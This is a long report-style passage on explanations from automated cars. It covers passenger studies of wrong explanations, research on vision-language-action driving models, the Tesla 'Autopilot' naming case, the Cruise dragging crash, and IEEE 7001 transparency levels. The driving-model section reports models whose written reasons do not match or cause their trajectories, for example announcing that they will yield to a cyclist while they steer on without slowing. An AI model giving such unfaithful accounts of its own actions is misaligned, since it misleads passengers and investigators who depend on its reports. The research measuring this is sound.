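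Passengers may need an explanation most when a driverless vehicle cannot continue normally and performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping at the side of the road. Brandt (2024), in *Transparent internal human machine interfaces in highly automated shuttles*, described this as an uncertain situation for people on a shuttle with no operator on board, and tested displays for it in an online study. Passengers on a stopped shuttle may have a safety decision to make, so they need to know whether to stay seated, whether it is safe to get out and whether help is coming. A message such as "Stopped because of a sensor fault. Stay inside. An operator will contact you" would be more useful to them than a precise account of which sensor had failed.

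## Wrong explanations and reliance on automated cars

Passengers in the Oxford simulator grew anxious when the car often misnamed what it was reacting to. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) studied how such errors affect people's willingness to rely on a car in *What Did My Car Say?*. Their study had about six times as many participants as the Oxford one, and some of the explanations participants received were wrong about the car's own actions as well as its surroundings.

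### One drive with three explanations

The researchers recruited the 232 participants from across the United States through email lists and a pool of students who take part in studies for credit. Their average age was 23.6, and about three quarters were women. They watched 10- to 30-second online videos of a simulated automated car in situations such as a pedestrian jumping into the road or a tyre going flat at speed. The researchers made the videos and wrote the explanations themselves, so neither came from a learned system.

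Participants saw each of nine situations three times. The car drove identically each time but gave a different explanation, which it spoke and displayed on the dashboard.

| Explanation | Example, when the car brakes for a pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Correct | "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." |
| Wrong reason | "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road." |
| Wrong action and reason | "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road." |

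The researchers wanted the driving to be faultless, so they dropped three of the 27 situations after noticing that the car had broken the speed limit, crossed the centre line or failed to yield properly.

| Average result | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Chose to rely on the car | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
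| Confidence in the car's driving ability (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Every difference between the columns was statistically significant. The fall in confidence surprised the researchers, because participants rated the car's driving ability lower when the explanation was wrong, even though the driving was the same. Part of the fall may come from the design, since participants saw each drive three times with only the explanation changed and could have guessed what the experiment was about. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that the repetition may have affected the ratings.

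Participants' general trust in automated cars did not change significantly over the session, even though 18 of the 27 explanations they received were wrong. They only felt that they understood less well why such cars make their decisions.

Participants said whether they would prefer to rely on an automated car or take control if the situation happened in the real world. They had no controls to operate, and a bad choice had no consequences for them. Their answers may be a poor guide to behaviour on the road, because what people report and what they do can differ, as in Taylor, Wang and Jeon's simulator study.

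### Which errors mattered most

Kaufman and colleagues recommend that designers who can improve only one part of an explanation start with the "what", the description of the car's action. Their averages only partly support this. A wrong reason alone lowered comfort by 1.11 points, and adding a wrong description of the action lowered it by another 0.77. The other three measures follow the same pattern. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of a wrong "what" because no group of videos paired one with a correct reason, a combination the researchers considered implausible.

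Satisfaction and confidence were almost half a point lower when the wrongly announced action would have caused a crash if the car had carried it out than when it would have been harmless. The difference in comfort was slightly smaller and not quite significant.

Participants also rated how harmful and how difficult each situation was. They were less comfortable, less confident in the driving and less willing to rely on the car when harm seemed more likely. They were more willing to rely on it when the driving looked difficult, perhaps because they doubted they could do better themselves. However, the separate effects of harm and difficulty are hard to estimate because the two ratings had a correlation of 0.69 across only 24 situations.

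A wrong reason reduced comfort more in difficult situations and less in harmful ones. When the action was wrong too, neither difficulty nor harm significantly affected comfort, perhaps because the error was serious enough to outweigh both.

After watching the videos, participants rated on a five-point scale how much various factors had influenced their decisions to rely on the car. A correct explanation of what the car was doing averaged 3.96, a correct explanation of why 3.91, the harm of the situation 3.75 and the car's driving ability 3.49. The difference between the first two was not significant. The study varied the explanations but not the driving, so these ratings do not show that passengers care more about a car's explanations than about its driving.

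### When a wrong explanation is a reason for doubt

A false explanation of good driving can make people reject a car they could safely rely on, while a plausible explanation of bad driving can make them rely on a car they should stop or override. Kaufman and colleagues tested only the first case. An experimenter could test the second by having the car pass too close to a cyclist while it announces "Giving the cyclist room", and recording how many people try to intervene.

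Whether a passenger should lose confidence after a wrong explanation depends on how the car produces its explanations. A hypothetical car handles 10% of situations badly. If its explanations and driving depend on the same perception, the explanations might be wrong in 50% of the situations it handles badly and 5% of those it handles well. If separate software writes the explanations, they might be wrong in 5% of situations, however well the car handles them.

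| Chance that the car is driving badly | Shared perception | Separate software |
|---|---|---|
| Before any explanation | 10% | 10% |
| After a wrong explanation | 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.045) = 53% | 10% |
| After a correct explanation | 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.855) = 6% | 10% |

The participants' loss of confidence would have been sensible if the car's explanations and driving relied on the same perception system. If separate software produced the explanations, participants would have had no reason to lose confidence over a wrong explanation or take reassurance from a correct one. Kaufman and colleagues suggest separate indicators to tell riders that the car can still drive well when its explanation is wrong, but warn that this would mislead people if the two systems were connected.

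Passengers who are told that the car braked for a cyclist can see whether a cyclist is crossing, but not whether the cyclist caused the braking. Testing whether the explanation gives the actual cause requires access to the controller.

### How a driving model writes a reason

Some learned driving models, called vision-language-action models, now produce a written reason along with a driving plan. The model receives camera images, the car's recent speed and movement, and often a navigation instruction. It first generates text, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side", and then produces a trajectory, a list of points the car should pass through over the next few seconds.

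Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write the two steps as

π(*a*, *z* | *o*) = π(*z* | *o*) × π(*a* | *z*, *o*)

where *o* is what the model observes, *z* the text and *a* the trajectory. The last term contains both *z* and *o*, so the trajectory can depend on the images and the car's speed directly, without passing through the text. In the strictest form of faithfulness, the last term would be π(*a* | *z*), and the text would carry everything that the trajectory depends on. One sentence about a stopped truck could hardly do that, since it leaves out how far away the truck is.

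The link between text and trajectory varies between models. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, describe three designs:

- AutoVLA produces the text and then the trajectory as one continuous sequence, so every point can depend on the words before it.
- Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 use a language model to write one sentence, and a separate component generates the trajectory from that model's internal state.
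- ORION's planner receives a numerical summary from the language model, not the written text.

Training can further weaken the link between a model's explanation and its decision. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), Song, Huai and colleagues created training examples for their models by giving GPT-4.1 the route a human driver later took and asking it to explain the logic. A model trained on such examples learns to write reasons that fit a known outcome. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) addresses whether seeing the outcome helps identify the real cause or only makes the outcome easier to justify.

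Foutter and colleagues also distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. Writing a reason first might improve a trajectory even if that was not the real reason for the action. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that a planner can produce a safe trajectory with a misleading explanation.

### Changing the text

If a written reason determines a car's trajectory, changing the reason should change the trajectory. Song and colleagues trained a model on about 50,000 driving examples, then replaced the decision in its text with an incompatible one from another scene. Its planning score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39.

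The trajectory did not depend much on what the cameras showed either. The score was 92.36 when the researchers replaced the camera images with contradictory ones, and a version trained without images or reasons scored 92.92. A version trained without the car's speed, past movement and navigation goal scored only 54.56. The models had mostly learned to continue the car's existing motion. When the researchers mirrored the car's past movement left to right, the planned manoeuvre switched sides, but the explanation still supported the original direction in every sample they inspected.

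Manalu and colleagues tested four models released by other teams. They changed the text and measured how far the trajectory moved on average, then subtracted the movement caused by a harmless rewording, since any change of words can shift the output slightly. For scale, they compared the result with the movement caused by blanking out the cameras. The percentages below are calculated from their published averages. They tested ORION on different scenes from the other three models.

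| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision taken from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 4% |
| ORION | 7% | −1% | 1% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 19% | 14% |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. The opposite was true of Alpamayo-1.5, whose trajectory responded consistently to changes in meaning.

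The researchers call the link between reasons and driving weak, but they compare it with the effect of blanking out every camera, which is a drastic change. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory by an average of 2.1 metres more than a harmless rewording did, which is more than half the width of a typical lane. A small response is also not always a fault, because the altered text contradicted the camera images and a car that followed the images would usually be safer. However, that car's written reasons would explain less of what it did.

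*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports a conflicting result for Alpamayo-1.5. Its trajectory stayed the same when the researchers inserted reasons for mutually inconsistent actions. They tested only one scene, whereas Manalu and colleagues used 349, so the finding that the text has some influence is better supported.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unaltered text described the car's direction correctly. When AutoVLA's text specified left or right, the trajectory ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another. Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory matched its text in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. The measure may understate Alpamayo's accuracy, because a car that moves slightly left within its lane on a road that bends right still ends up on the right.

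A stated reason can describe an action well without doing much to cause it. AutoVLA's text was a good guide to the car's direction, but changing the decision in the text had a fairly small effect. A passenger who saw AutoVLA announce a left turn and then turn left could not tell how much the text had influenced the turn.

### Changing the scene

Researchers can also change the input images instead of the text. Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to erase objects that three of the models had named in their reasons, such as a stopped truck, along with the objects' shadows and reflections. None of the new reasons the models generated cited the missing object, which is good evidence that the text depends on the images. But the trajectory did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's reason changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left because of another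 vehicle, while its trajectory stayed about the same.

Foutter and colleagues added hazards, such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. When a cyclist appeared in the road, Alpamayo-1.5 generated an explanation that it would yield, but its trajectory steered without slowing down. Another model generated an explanation that it should slow down and a trajectory that sped up. In both cases the explanation was plausible but the driving was bad, a combination that Kaufman and colleagues did not test on people. A passenger who read "yielding to cyclist" would have had a reason to relax while the car was failing to brake.

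The team had also trained its own driving model to produce more consistent text. A second model, Pinocchio, checked whether the description matched the scene, whether each step followed from the one before, and whether the trajectory matched the stated decision and its justification. During training, the team rewarded the driving model for passing these checks as well as for accurate trajectories. On about 20,000 test scenes from Germany, 61.4% of its outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded mainly for accuracy, but its trajectories were about 4% less accurate.

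The benefit was small when hazards appeared. The model's trajectory responded appropriately in 31.8% of the scenes and its text in 18.2%, but only 7.6% had an appropriate response that the text correctly attributed to the hazard, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The reported 1.6-fold improvement amounts to about five scenes compared with three. The hazards were artificial and another AI model, Gemini, judged the responses, so the percentages are weak evidence of how these cars would perform on a road.

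Consistency also does not establish faithfulness, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. A model could calculate its trajectory from the images alone and still write text that matches the trajectory perfectly. Training for consistency might then make the text more convincing without making it explain more accurately how the model chose the trajectory.

Understanding a scene and planning a route through it can be separate abilities too. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models which things in a scene affected the car. At a green light, for example, the light is the reason the car proceeds, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb could soon matter, and a parked car off to the side is irrelevant. Models that answered more questions correctly did not predict noticeably better trajectories (correlation −0.1), though with only 13 models a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible. The driving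 models also tended to treat visible but irrelevant objects as causes. Citing such an object in an explanation is a particular risk because a passenger can see it and will probably find the reason convincing.

Designers could avoid some of these errors by generating the "what" from the planned trajectory. If the trajectory slows the car to a stop, ordinary software can display "Stopping" without using the generated text, so the car would never announce that it was yielding while it kept its speed. The "why" is harder to guarantee because a written reason is itself an output that someone has to test, unlike SHAP scores, which at least come from tests of the controller's output.

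### Over-reliance in other tasks

Outside control systems, explanations have increased over-reliance in some studies and reduced it in others. Kaufman and colleagues cite Kenny and colleagues (2021) as evidence of an increase. They also cite a study by Cabitza and colleagues (2024) in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* found a decrease when tasks were hard. People in such experiments usually judge a proposal before anyone acts on it, but a passenger or supervising driver hears an explanation while the car is already moving.

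In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, Srivastava and Feigh (2024) used data from 180 people who made decisions with a recommender system. They compared one-sentence explanations of the system's suggestion with relevant facts about the situation. The explanations always supported the suggestion, even when it was wrong. Both kinds of help led to the same level of agreement with the system, but people who saw the facts were less inclined to over-rely on it and better at identifying the conditions in which it made mistakes.

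A display of the objects a car has detected gives passengers similar facts, which they can check without knowing whether the car's stated reason for its last action was true.

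## What companies tell the public about automated cars

Most people have never ridden in an automated car or seen a display of what one detects. They learn what such cars can do from product names, advertisements, manuals and news of crashes. A one-word name like "Autopilot" serves as an explanation of the whole system, and a driver may act on it before getting any message from the dashboard.

Companies' descriptions of automated cars can leave people with badly wrong beliefs. In a 2018 survey for the safety organisations Thatcham Research and Euro NCAP, more than half of UK drivers thought they could already buy a self-driving car, and one in ten believed they could take a quick nap while using assisted driving (Which?, 2019).

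Public statements by Tesla and the robotaxi company Cruise led to the best-documented disputes. Both companies used trained neural networks, at least to recognise what was around the car. But the disputes were about what people understood about the products, and few members of the public could have known which parts of the driving were learned.

### What drivers infer from a name

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers, tested whether a driver-assistance system's name alone changes what people consider safe. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 drivers in 2018. Interviewers asked each driver about two of five names, chosen at random: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, and Traffic Jam Assist, which Audi and Acura both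 used. All five names belonged to level 2 systems, which drivers must supervise constantly. The interviewers did not mention the brands or describe the systems.

According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*, 48% of people asked about the name Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. The figure was 33% or lower for each of the other system names. Each name received about 800 answers, so a gap of 15 percentage points is too large to be explained by chance.

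Because interviewers assigned the names at random, the survey is good evidence that hearing "Autopilot" changed people's answers. It is weaker evidence that the word's meaning caused the change, because Autopilot was already famous in 2018 and some respondents may have been thinking of news stories or videos about Teslas. A survey with invented names could measure the effect of a name's meaning separately from the effect of its reputation.

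### What regular users believe

People who use a system every week know much more about it than its name. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports an IIHS phone and online survey of regular users of three systems.

| System | Users surveyed | Comfortable letting it drive without watching the road |
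|---|---|---|
| Super Cruise | 200 | 53% |
| Autopilot | 202 | 42% |
| ProPILOT Assist | 202 | 12% |

All three groups also said they were more likely to do things like eat or text while using the system than while driving unassisted.

IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes the same percentages as the shares of users who were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. This wording is slightly stronger than the table's, which comes from an earlier summary by Mueller and colleagues. A driver might be comfortable looking away on an empty motorway but still know that the car cannot manage a city street. Even so, looking away is unsafe with all three systems.

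Super Cruise gave regular users the most confidence, while Autopilot ranked first in the name survey. If the two groups really felt the same, a gap of 11 points would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads while a camera checks that they are looking ahead. Some users may have concluded that if they can take their hands off the wheel, they can also take their eyes off the road. If so, a system's design can mislead users more than its name does.

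### California's case against Tesla

In July 2022, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading advertising. California DMV's *In the Matter of the Accusation Against Tesla Inc* (2022) lists four statements that appeared mainly on Tesla's website, on at least five dates between May 2021 and July 2022:

- the name "Autopilot"
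- the name "Full Self-Driving Capability"
- a claim that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat"
- a description of a car that would look up its owner's destination in a calendar, drive there through city streets and park itself

The DMV alleged that these statements presented the cars as autonomous, which they were not.

Tesla had also published disclaimers, including a statement that the features enabled at the time "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". The DMV said this did not remedy the violation, because it contradicted the claims it accompanied.

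A careful reader could reconcile the two by assuming that the car is designed for a future in which it drives alone, while today's features need supervision. According to Which?, Tesla promised in 2019 that the cars it was then making would become capable of full automation after software updates and changes in the law. But drivers deciding whether to look away need to know only what the car can do now. Adding a forecast makes the explanation longer and the relevant part harder to find.

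Early in its defence, Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). The company also claimed that the case violated its right to free speech. An administrative judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2024, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). Tesla's arguments had little to do with what drivers understood, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, had addressed that in a 2020 interview quoted by The Drive. He called it "idiotic" to suppose that new owners would instantly trust the car to drive itself because of its name.

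After a five-day hearing in July 2025, the judge found against Tesla. Electrek (2026) quotes her conclusion that the naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". She proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced on 16 December that the department had adopted her findings about both names but softened the penalty. The department permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and said it would suspend the dealer licence only if Tesla did not deal with its use of the term "Autopilot" within 60 days.

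California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on 17 February that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. The company had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Carscoops (2026) reports that Tesla went further and discontinued the Autopilot feature itself in the US and Canada.

Tesla had sued the DMV on 13 February to overturn the order and regain the right to use both names. The Los Angeles Times article *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026) reports Tesla's argument that no one could buy or use the car without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that it was not autonomous. The suit was apparently still undecided in late 2026.

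In a filing with the state's utilities commission about ride services, Tesla opposed new advertising rules for cars with assisted driving, arguing that existing law already protected consumers. One of the provisions it cited bans claims that a product has characteristics it lacks. The DMV had used the same provision in its accusation.

### Who read which statement

Tesla buyers in California brought a separate case over the company's claims about self-driving. In 2025, a court allowed them to sue as a group. Tushnet (2025), in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, quotes the court's reasoning that almost all consumers who spend thousands of dollars on a self-driving package would first read Tesla's description of it. The court also thought other sources, such as YouTube videos of cars driving themselves, reinforced Tesla's message that full self-driving was coming.

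A federal appeals court overturned that decision on 16 October 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* attributes the ruling to a lack of proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The ruling decided whether the buyers could sue together, not whether Tesla had misled them. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the buyers have since asked the full court to reconsider.

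What buyers saw matters in both disputes. Tesla's suit against the DMV relies on every buyer having seen the disclaimers, while the appeals court in the other dispute found no proof that every buyer had seen a particular claim. Both can be true because a buyer might skip a web page but still have to click through a notice when ordering. A record of every page each buyer opened would still not show what they believed when they started driving the car.

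### Whether a name causes unsafe use

According to a report reposted by CCStartup, the judge in the DMV case ruled that the DMV can regulate advertising without evidence that it deceived or harmed anyone, anticipating Tesla's complaint that "not one single customer" had come forward with a problem. Her decision is a legal judgment about wording. It did not require her to decide whether "Autopilot" had led anyone to drive dangerously, so it adds little to the evidence on safety.

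To show that a name causes unsafe use, researchers would need evidence that it changes what drivers believe, that the belief changes how they drive, and that the change in driving leads to more crashes. The telephone survey provides evidence about belief, but mostly among people who had never used the system they were asked about. Musk's objection was about new owners, so the survey cannot show whether he was right.

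The survey of regular users comes closer to measuring behaviour, but it relies on what people were willing to admit. IIHS also could not assign cars to users at random. Drivers who like to text may choose a car that seems to allow it, and Autopilot differs from ProPILOT Assist in its abilities, advertising and reminders as well as its name. Experience with the car can also affect how people drive, as it seemed to for some drivers on the Swedish test track.

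Individual crashes can't show whether a feature's name affects how people drive. In 2019, a driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot when he bent down to get a phone he had dropped. His Tesla ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 100 km/h and hit a parked car, killing a 22-year-old woman and seriously injuring her boyfriend. A jury found Tesla partly responsible, and in February 2026 a federal judge refused to overturn the $243 million verdict, as Ta Nea's *Kαμπάνα σε Tesla* (2026) reports. The verdict doesn't establish whether the driver would have acted differently if the feature had been called "Driving Assistant".

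Tesla withdrew the name "Autopilot" and the feature together, so if crashes fell in 2026, nobody could tell which change was responsible. Researchers could better test the name's effect by lending drivers identical cars, telling half of them that the system is called "Autopilot" and the other half "Driving Assistant", and recording how long they look away from the road.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

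Companies also explain automated cars to the public after crashes, when people want to know whether the cars are safe to be near. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), stopping with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

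*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) explains that the car's second movement was an attempted minimal-risk manoeuvre. The car had not detected that the pedestrian was underneath it.

Cruise accurately reported that a human driver had hit the pedestrian first and that the robotaxi had braked. Audiences learned different things about the robotaxi's second movement.

| Audience | What it learned about the movement after the impact |
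|---|---|
| Press | Cruise described the first impact and showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging |
| California DMV | By the DMV's account, the video it saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not mention any further movement |
| Investigators hired by Cruise | They had recordings, technical data and interviews with staff, which covered the dragging |

Cruise disputed the DMV's account and said it had played the full video at a meeting the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to play the full video but that a poor internet connection had probably kept regulators from seeing it clearly. The staff had expected regulators to understand the video without explanation, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud.

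If that is right, Cruise offered the regulators more detail than a summary would have, but the regulators still missed the most important fact. Even with a good connection, viewers who had heard only about the first impact might not have understood what they saw when the car moved again, and one spoken sentence of explanation would have prevented the misunderstanding.

According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the contractors who assisted the cars remotely seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, while Cruise's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. The company's first statements to reporters may therefore have been honest mistakes, but Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise kept giving the press the incomplete account after its leaders knew about the dragging.

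### What each audience needed to know

Reporters and residents needed to know that the car had moved with a person underneath, but not how its sensors had failed. An adequate statement could have been short: "A driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of our car. Our car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet." Without the last clause, readers would reasonably have concluded that the human driver was to blame and that the robotaxi had responded as well as possible.

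Regulators needed the same fact, and they also needed to know why the car moved again after the first impact. The DMV had to decide whether Cruise's other cars could stay on the road, which depended on whether they would also try to pull over without checking underneath. The cause of the first impact mattered less to that decision, since any driver might hit someone who is thrown in front of them.

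The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because it judged that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Given the safety finding, the DMV might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had disclosed everything. Still, the omission made regulators' concern about one manoeuvre into a wider concern about whether they could believe the company. Cruise then took its cars off the road, many of its leaders lost their jobs, and it cut 24% of its workforce.

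Engineers needed enough detail to prevent a repeat. Besides the law firm's report, which focused on possible culpability and whether the company had complied with regulations, Cruise commissioned a technical analysis of the causes. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) draws on both and argues that the robotaxi had several ways to avoid hitting the pedestrian. It also argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging either by having the car wait for a remote worker's confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian, or by keeping a safety driver on board.

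A public statement that added only the dragging would still have left the impression that the first collision was unavoidable, which these findings put in doubt. Outside engineers could not fully examine whether it was avoidable, because the published analysis was partly redacted and in some respects incomplete.

### Whether plain statements and education help

Companies can try to correct misunderstandings about automated cars by stating the limits plainly, as Tesla did in its manual. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in 2019 that the manual clearly described Autopilot's steering as a "hands-on feature", but that the message "clearly hasn't reached everybody" (Insurance Journal, 2019). He was commenting on the telephone survey, most of whose respondents had presumably never opened a Tesla manual. The survey therefore shows that a manual does little to inform the wider public, but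 it doesn't show that manuals fail to inform owners.

The later survey is more relevant to owners. Many regular users felt comfortable not watching the road, even though their systems came with warnings and crashes had been widely reported. This is good evidence that warnings do not correct everyone's beliefs. It does not show that warnings have no effect, because IIHS had no comparable group of users who had never received one, and that group might have been even more careless.

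A second IIHS study from 2019 tested whether a brief lesson helps. Eighty volunteers watched videos of the dashboard of a car with assisted driving, and half of them first received a short introduction to its icons. Most of those without the introduction had trouble telling when the car had stopped keeping itself in its lane. Many of those with it could tell, but often could not explain why it had happened. The introduction was useful for reading the icons, but it did not teach people to foresee when the car would need help. The volunteers were also watching a screen for changes, which a driver on a long motorway journey may not be doing. Instruction looks even less reliable when drivers have to act on it, given the crashes among trained drivers on the Swedish test track.

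Demonstrations could undermine plain statements about a car's limits. A successful test drive or an online video shows what the car can do, and a viewer may watch hundreds of videos without seeing it miss an obstacle. A dealer could instead demonstrate a limit by letting a buyer sit in the car while it fails to brake for a foam block. The buyer might remember this longer than a sentence in a manual, but might also conclude that foam blocks are the only obstacles the car misses.

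Tesla's new name, "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", makes the need for supervision prominent but keeps the words that gave the opposite impression. IIHS could repeat its telephone survey with a random half of the sample hearing the name with "Supervised" and the other half hearing it without. If far fewer people in the first group thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel, that would suggest that one word can correct a misleading name. If the two groups' answers barely differed, manufacturers would have to change the rest of the name too.

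## Standards and laws that set explanations by audience

Standards and laws can set out in advance what a company should tell each audience, whereas California's regulators challenged Tesla's product names years after the company started using them. IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, has a separate transparency scale for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5.

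The IEEE standard covers both learned and rule-based systems. IEEE describes its general principle as that people should be able to find out why and how any autonomous system behaved as it did. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the thinking behind the draft, which defines transparency as honest information that is relevant to the causes of an action and presented in a form meaningful to its audience. The definition therefore requires explanations to be faithful as well as suited to their audience.

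### Levels for users and the public

*Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) describes the levels for users in general terms, and Winfield and colleagues give a simplified version for robots.

| Level | Any autonomous system | A robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accessible information on scenarios and general principles | A user manual |
| 2 | Interactive training material | An interactive visualisation or simulation |
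| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of the latest activity | A "why did you just do that?" function |
| 4 | A brief, immediate explanation of what the system does in a given situation | A "what would you do if…?" function |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | Not defined in the draft |

Level 3 roughly matches the reasons level in Chen and colleagues' three-level model, and level 4 is close to the model's forecast level. Winfield and colleagues considered levels 3 and 4 beyond what robots could do in 2021. TalkToAgent has since answered "why" and "what if" questions about a simulated set of water tanks, although some of its answers were wrong.

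A higher level does not always mean a deeper explanation. Levels 1 and 2 differ mainly in medium, like the paper and on-screen procedures in the formaldehyde experiment. The user levels are also not cumulative, so a system can reach level 4 without a manual.

These levels are for non-expert users. The standard distinguishes them from domain experts, who know the work, and expert users, who know the system. A non-expert may encounter the system once or use it every day, so frequent use does not make someone an expert. For a driverless shuttle, a daily commuter would be a non-expert, an experienced bus dispatcher would be a domain expert, and the technician who maintains the software would be an expert user.

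For the public, level 1 requires a system that people are unlikely to mistake for anything else and that identifies itself at the start of an interaction. Later levels add warnings and information about the data the system records, since its cameras may film people who never chose to use it. In an example by Winfield and colleagues, a hospital's robot vacuum cleaner also uses lights and sounds to show what it is doing.

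A pedestrian could learn from the first two levels that a shuttle is driverless and has cameras, but not whether the shuttle has detected them. These levels also don't cover what a company tells the press after a crash, and Cruise didn't tell the press that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Winfield and colleagues think the public also needs debates, documentaries and balanced journalism, but a designer cannot build these into a vehicle.

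### Scoring a driverless shuttle

Engineers have begun to write requirements for the AI in such vehicles, as Hussain, Caritey and colleagues did in *Integration of AI Specifications into Design Standards*. The shuttle below and its IEEE 7001 scores are invented.

| Group | What the shuttle company provides | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | A leaflet on how the shuttle behaves, and a "Why have we stopped?" button | 1 and 3 |
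| Public and bystanders | A sign and a spoken message that identify the shuttle as driverless | 1 |
| Safety certifiers | A description of the system and of how the company validated it | 2 |
| Accident investigators | A video recorder | 1 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | A quality-management certificate | 1 |

Suppose the shuttle brakes hard and a passenger falls. She presses the button and hears "Stopped for a cyclist," but she can do little with that explanation. Investigators later see no cyclist in the video. They have no record of what the sensors detected, so they lack an explanation that might help them prevent another fall.

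The levels for investigators build on one another. Level 2 adds a time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and the signals sent to the steering and brakes. Level 3 adds the main decisions and a standard data format, level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for viewing the log. Recording reasons as well as events has mattered in practice. According to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, investigators of driverless-car crashes often had data from simple recorders that showed what had gone wrong but not why.

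Another shuttle could have the opposite profile, with level 5 logs for investigators and only a leaflet for passengers. The standard does not specify which profile is right. Winfield and colleagues recommend choosing the levels through an ethical risk assessment, with higher levels for systems that could do more harm. They did not require levels 3 and 4 for users of the hospital vacuum cleaner, because it has few behaviours and already signals them with lights and sounds.

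Compliance requires only level 1 for a single group, so a shuttle with only a passenger leaflet would pass. Winfield and colleagues say that calling a system "compliant" without further detail would be misleading, and that an assessment should state the level for each group. An operator who advertised only the word "compliant" would mislead the public, as carmakers have done with product names.

### What an IEEE 7001 assessor checks

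An assessor checks whether a feature is demonstrably present, but the levels don't require evidence that anyone understands the explanation or acts better. The "Why have we stopped?" button would qualify for level 3 even if most passengers misunderstood the answer. However, the definition of transparency calls for honest and meaningful information, so an assessor could reasonably ask for a test with passengers.

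Checking only that explanations are present is especially risky with learned driving models that write their own reasons. Manalu and colleagues found that those reasons may have little influence on the driving. A log of these reasons would cover every decision and could appear to satisfy level 4, yet mislead investigators. The plainer level 2 log might be more useful. If the company had also kept the exact version of the policy, engineers could test it on the recorded readings.

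Winfield and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems, including that a system can introduce errors when it interprets its own log and that explanations can make people over-confident. Their other example, a robot teddy bear, shows how hard it is to prevent over-confidence. Its risk assessment lists the danger that children and parents will trust it too much. The remedy in the transparency assessment is a manual that warns parents, but a manual did not stop some drivers on the Swedish test track from crashing.

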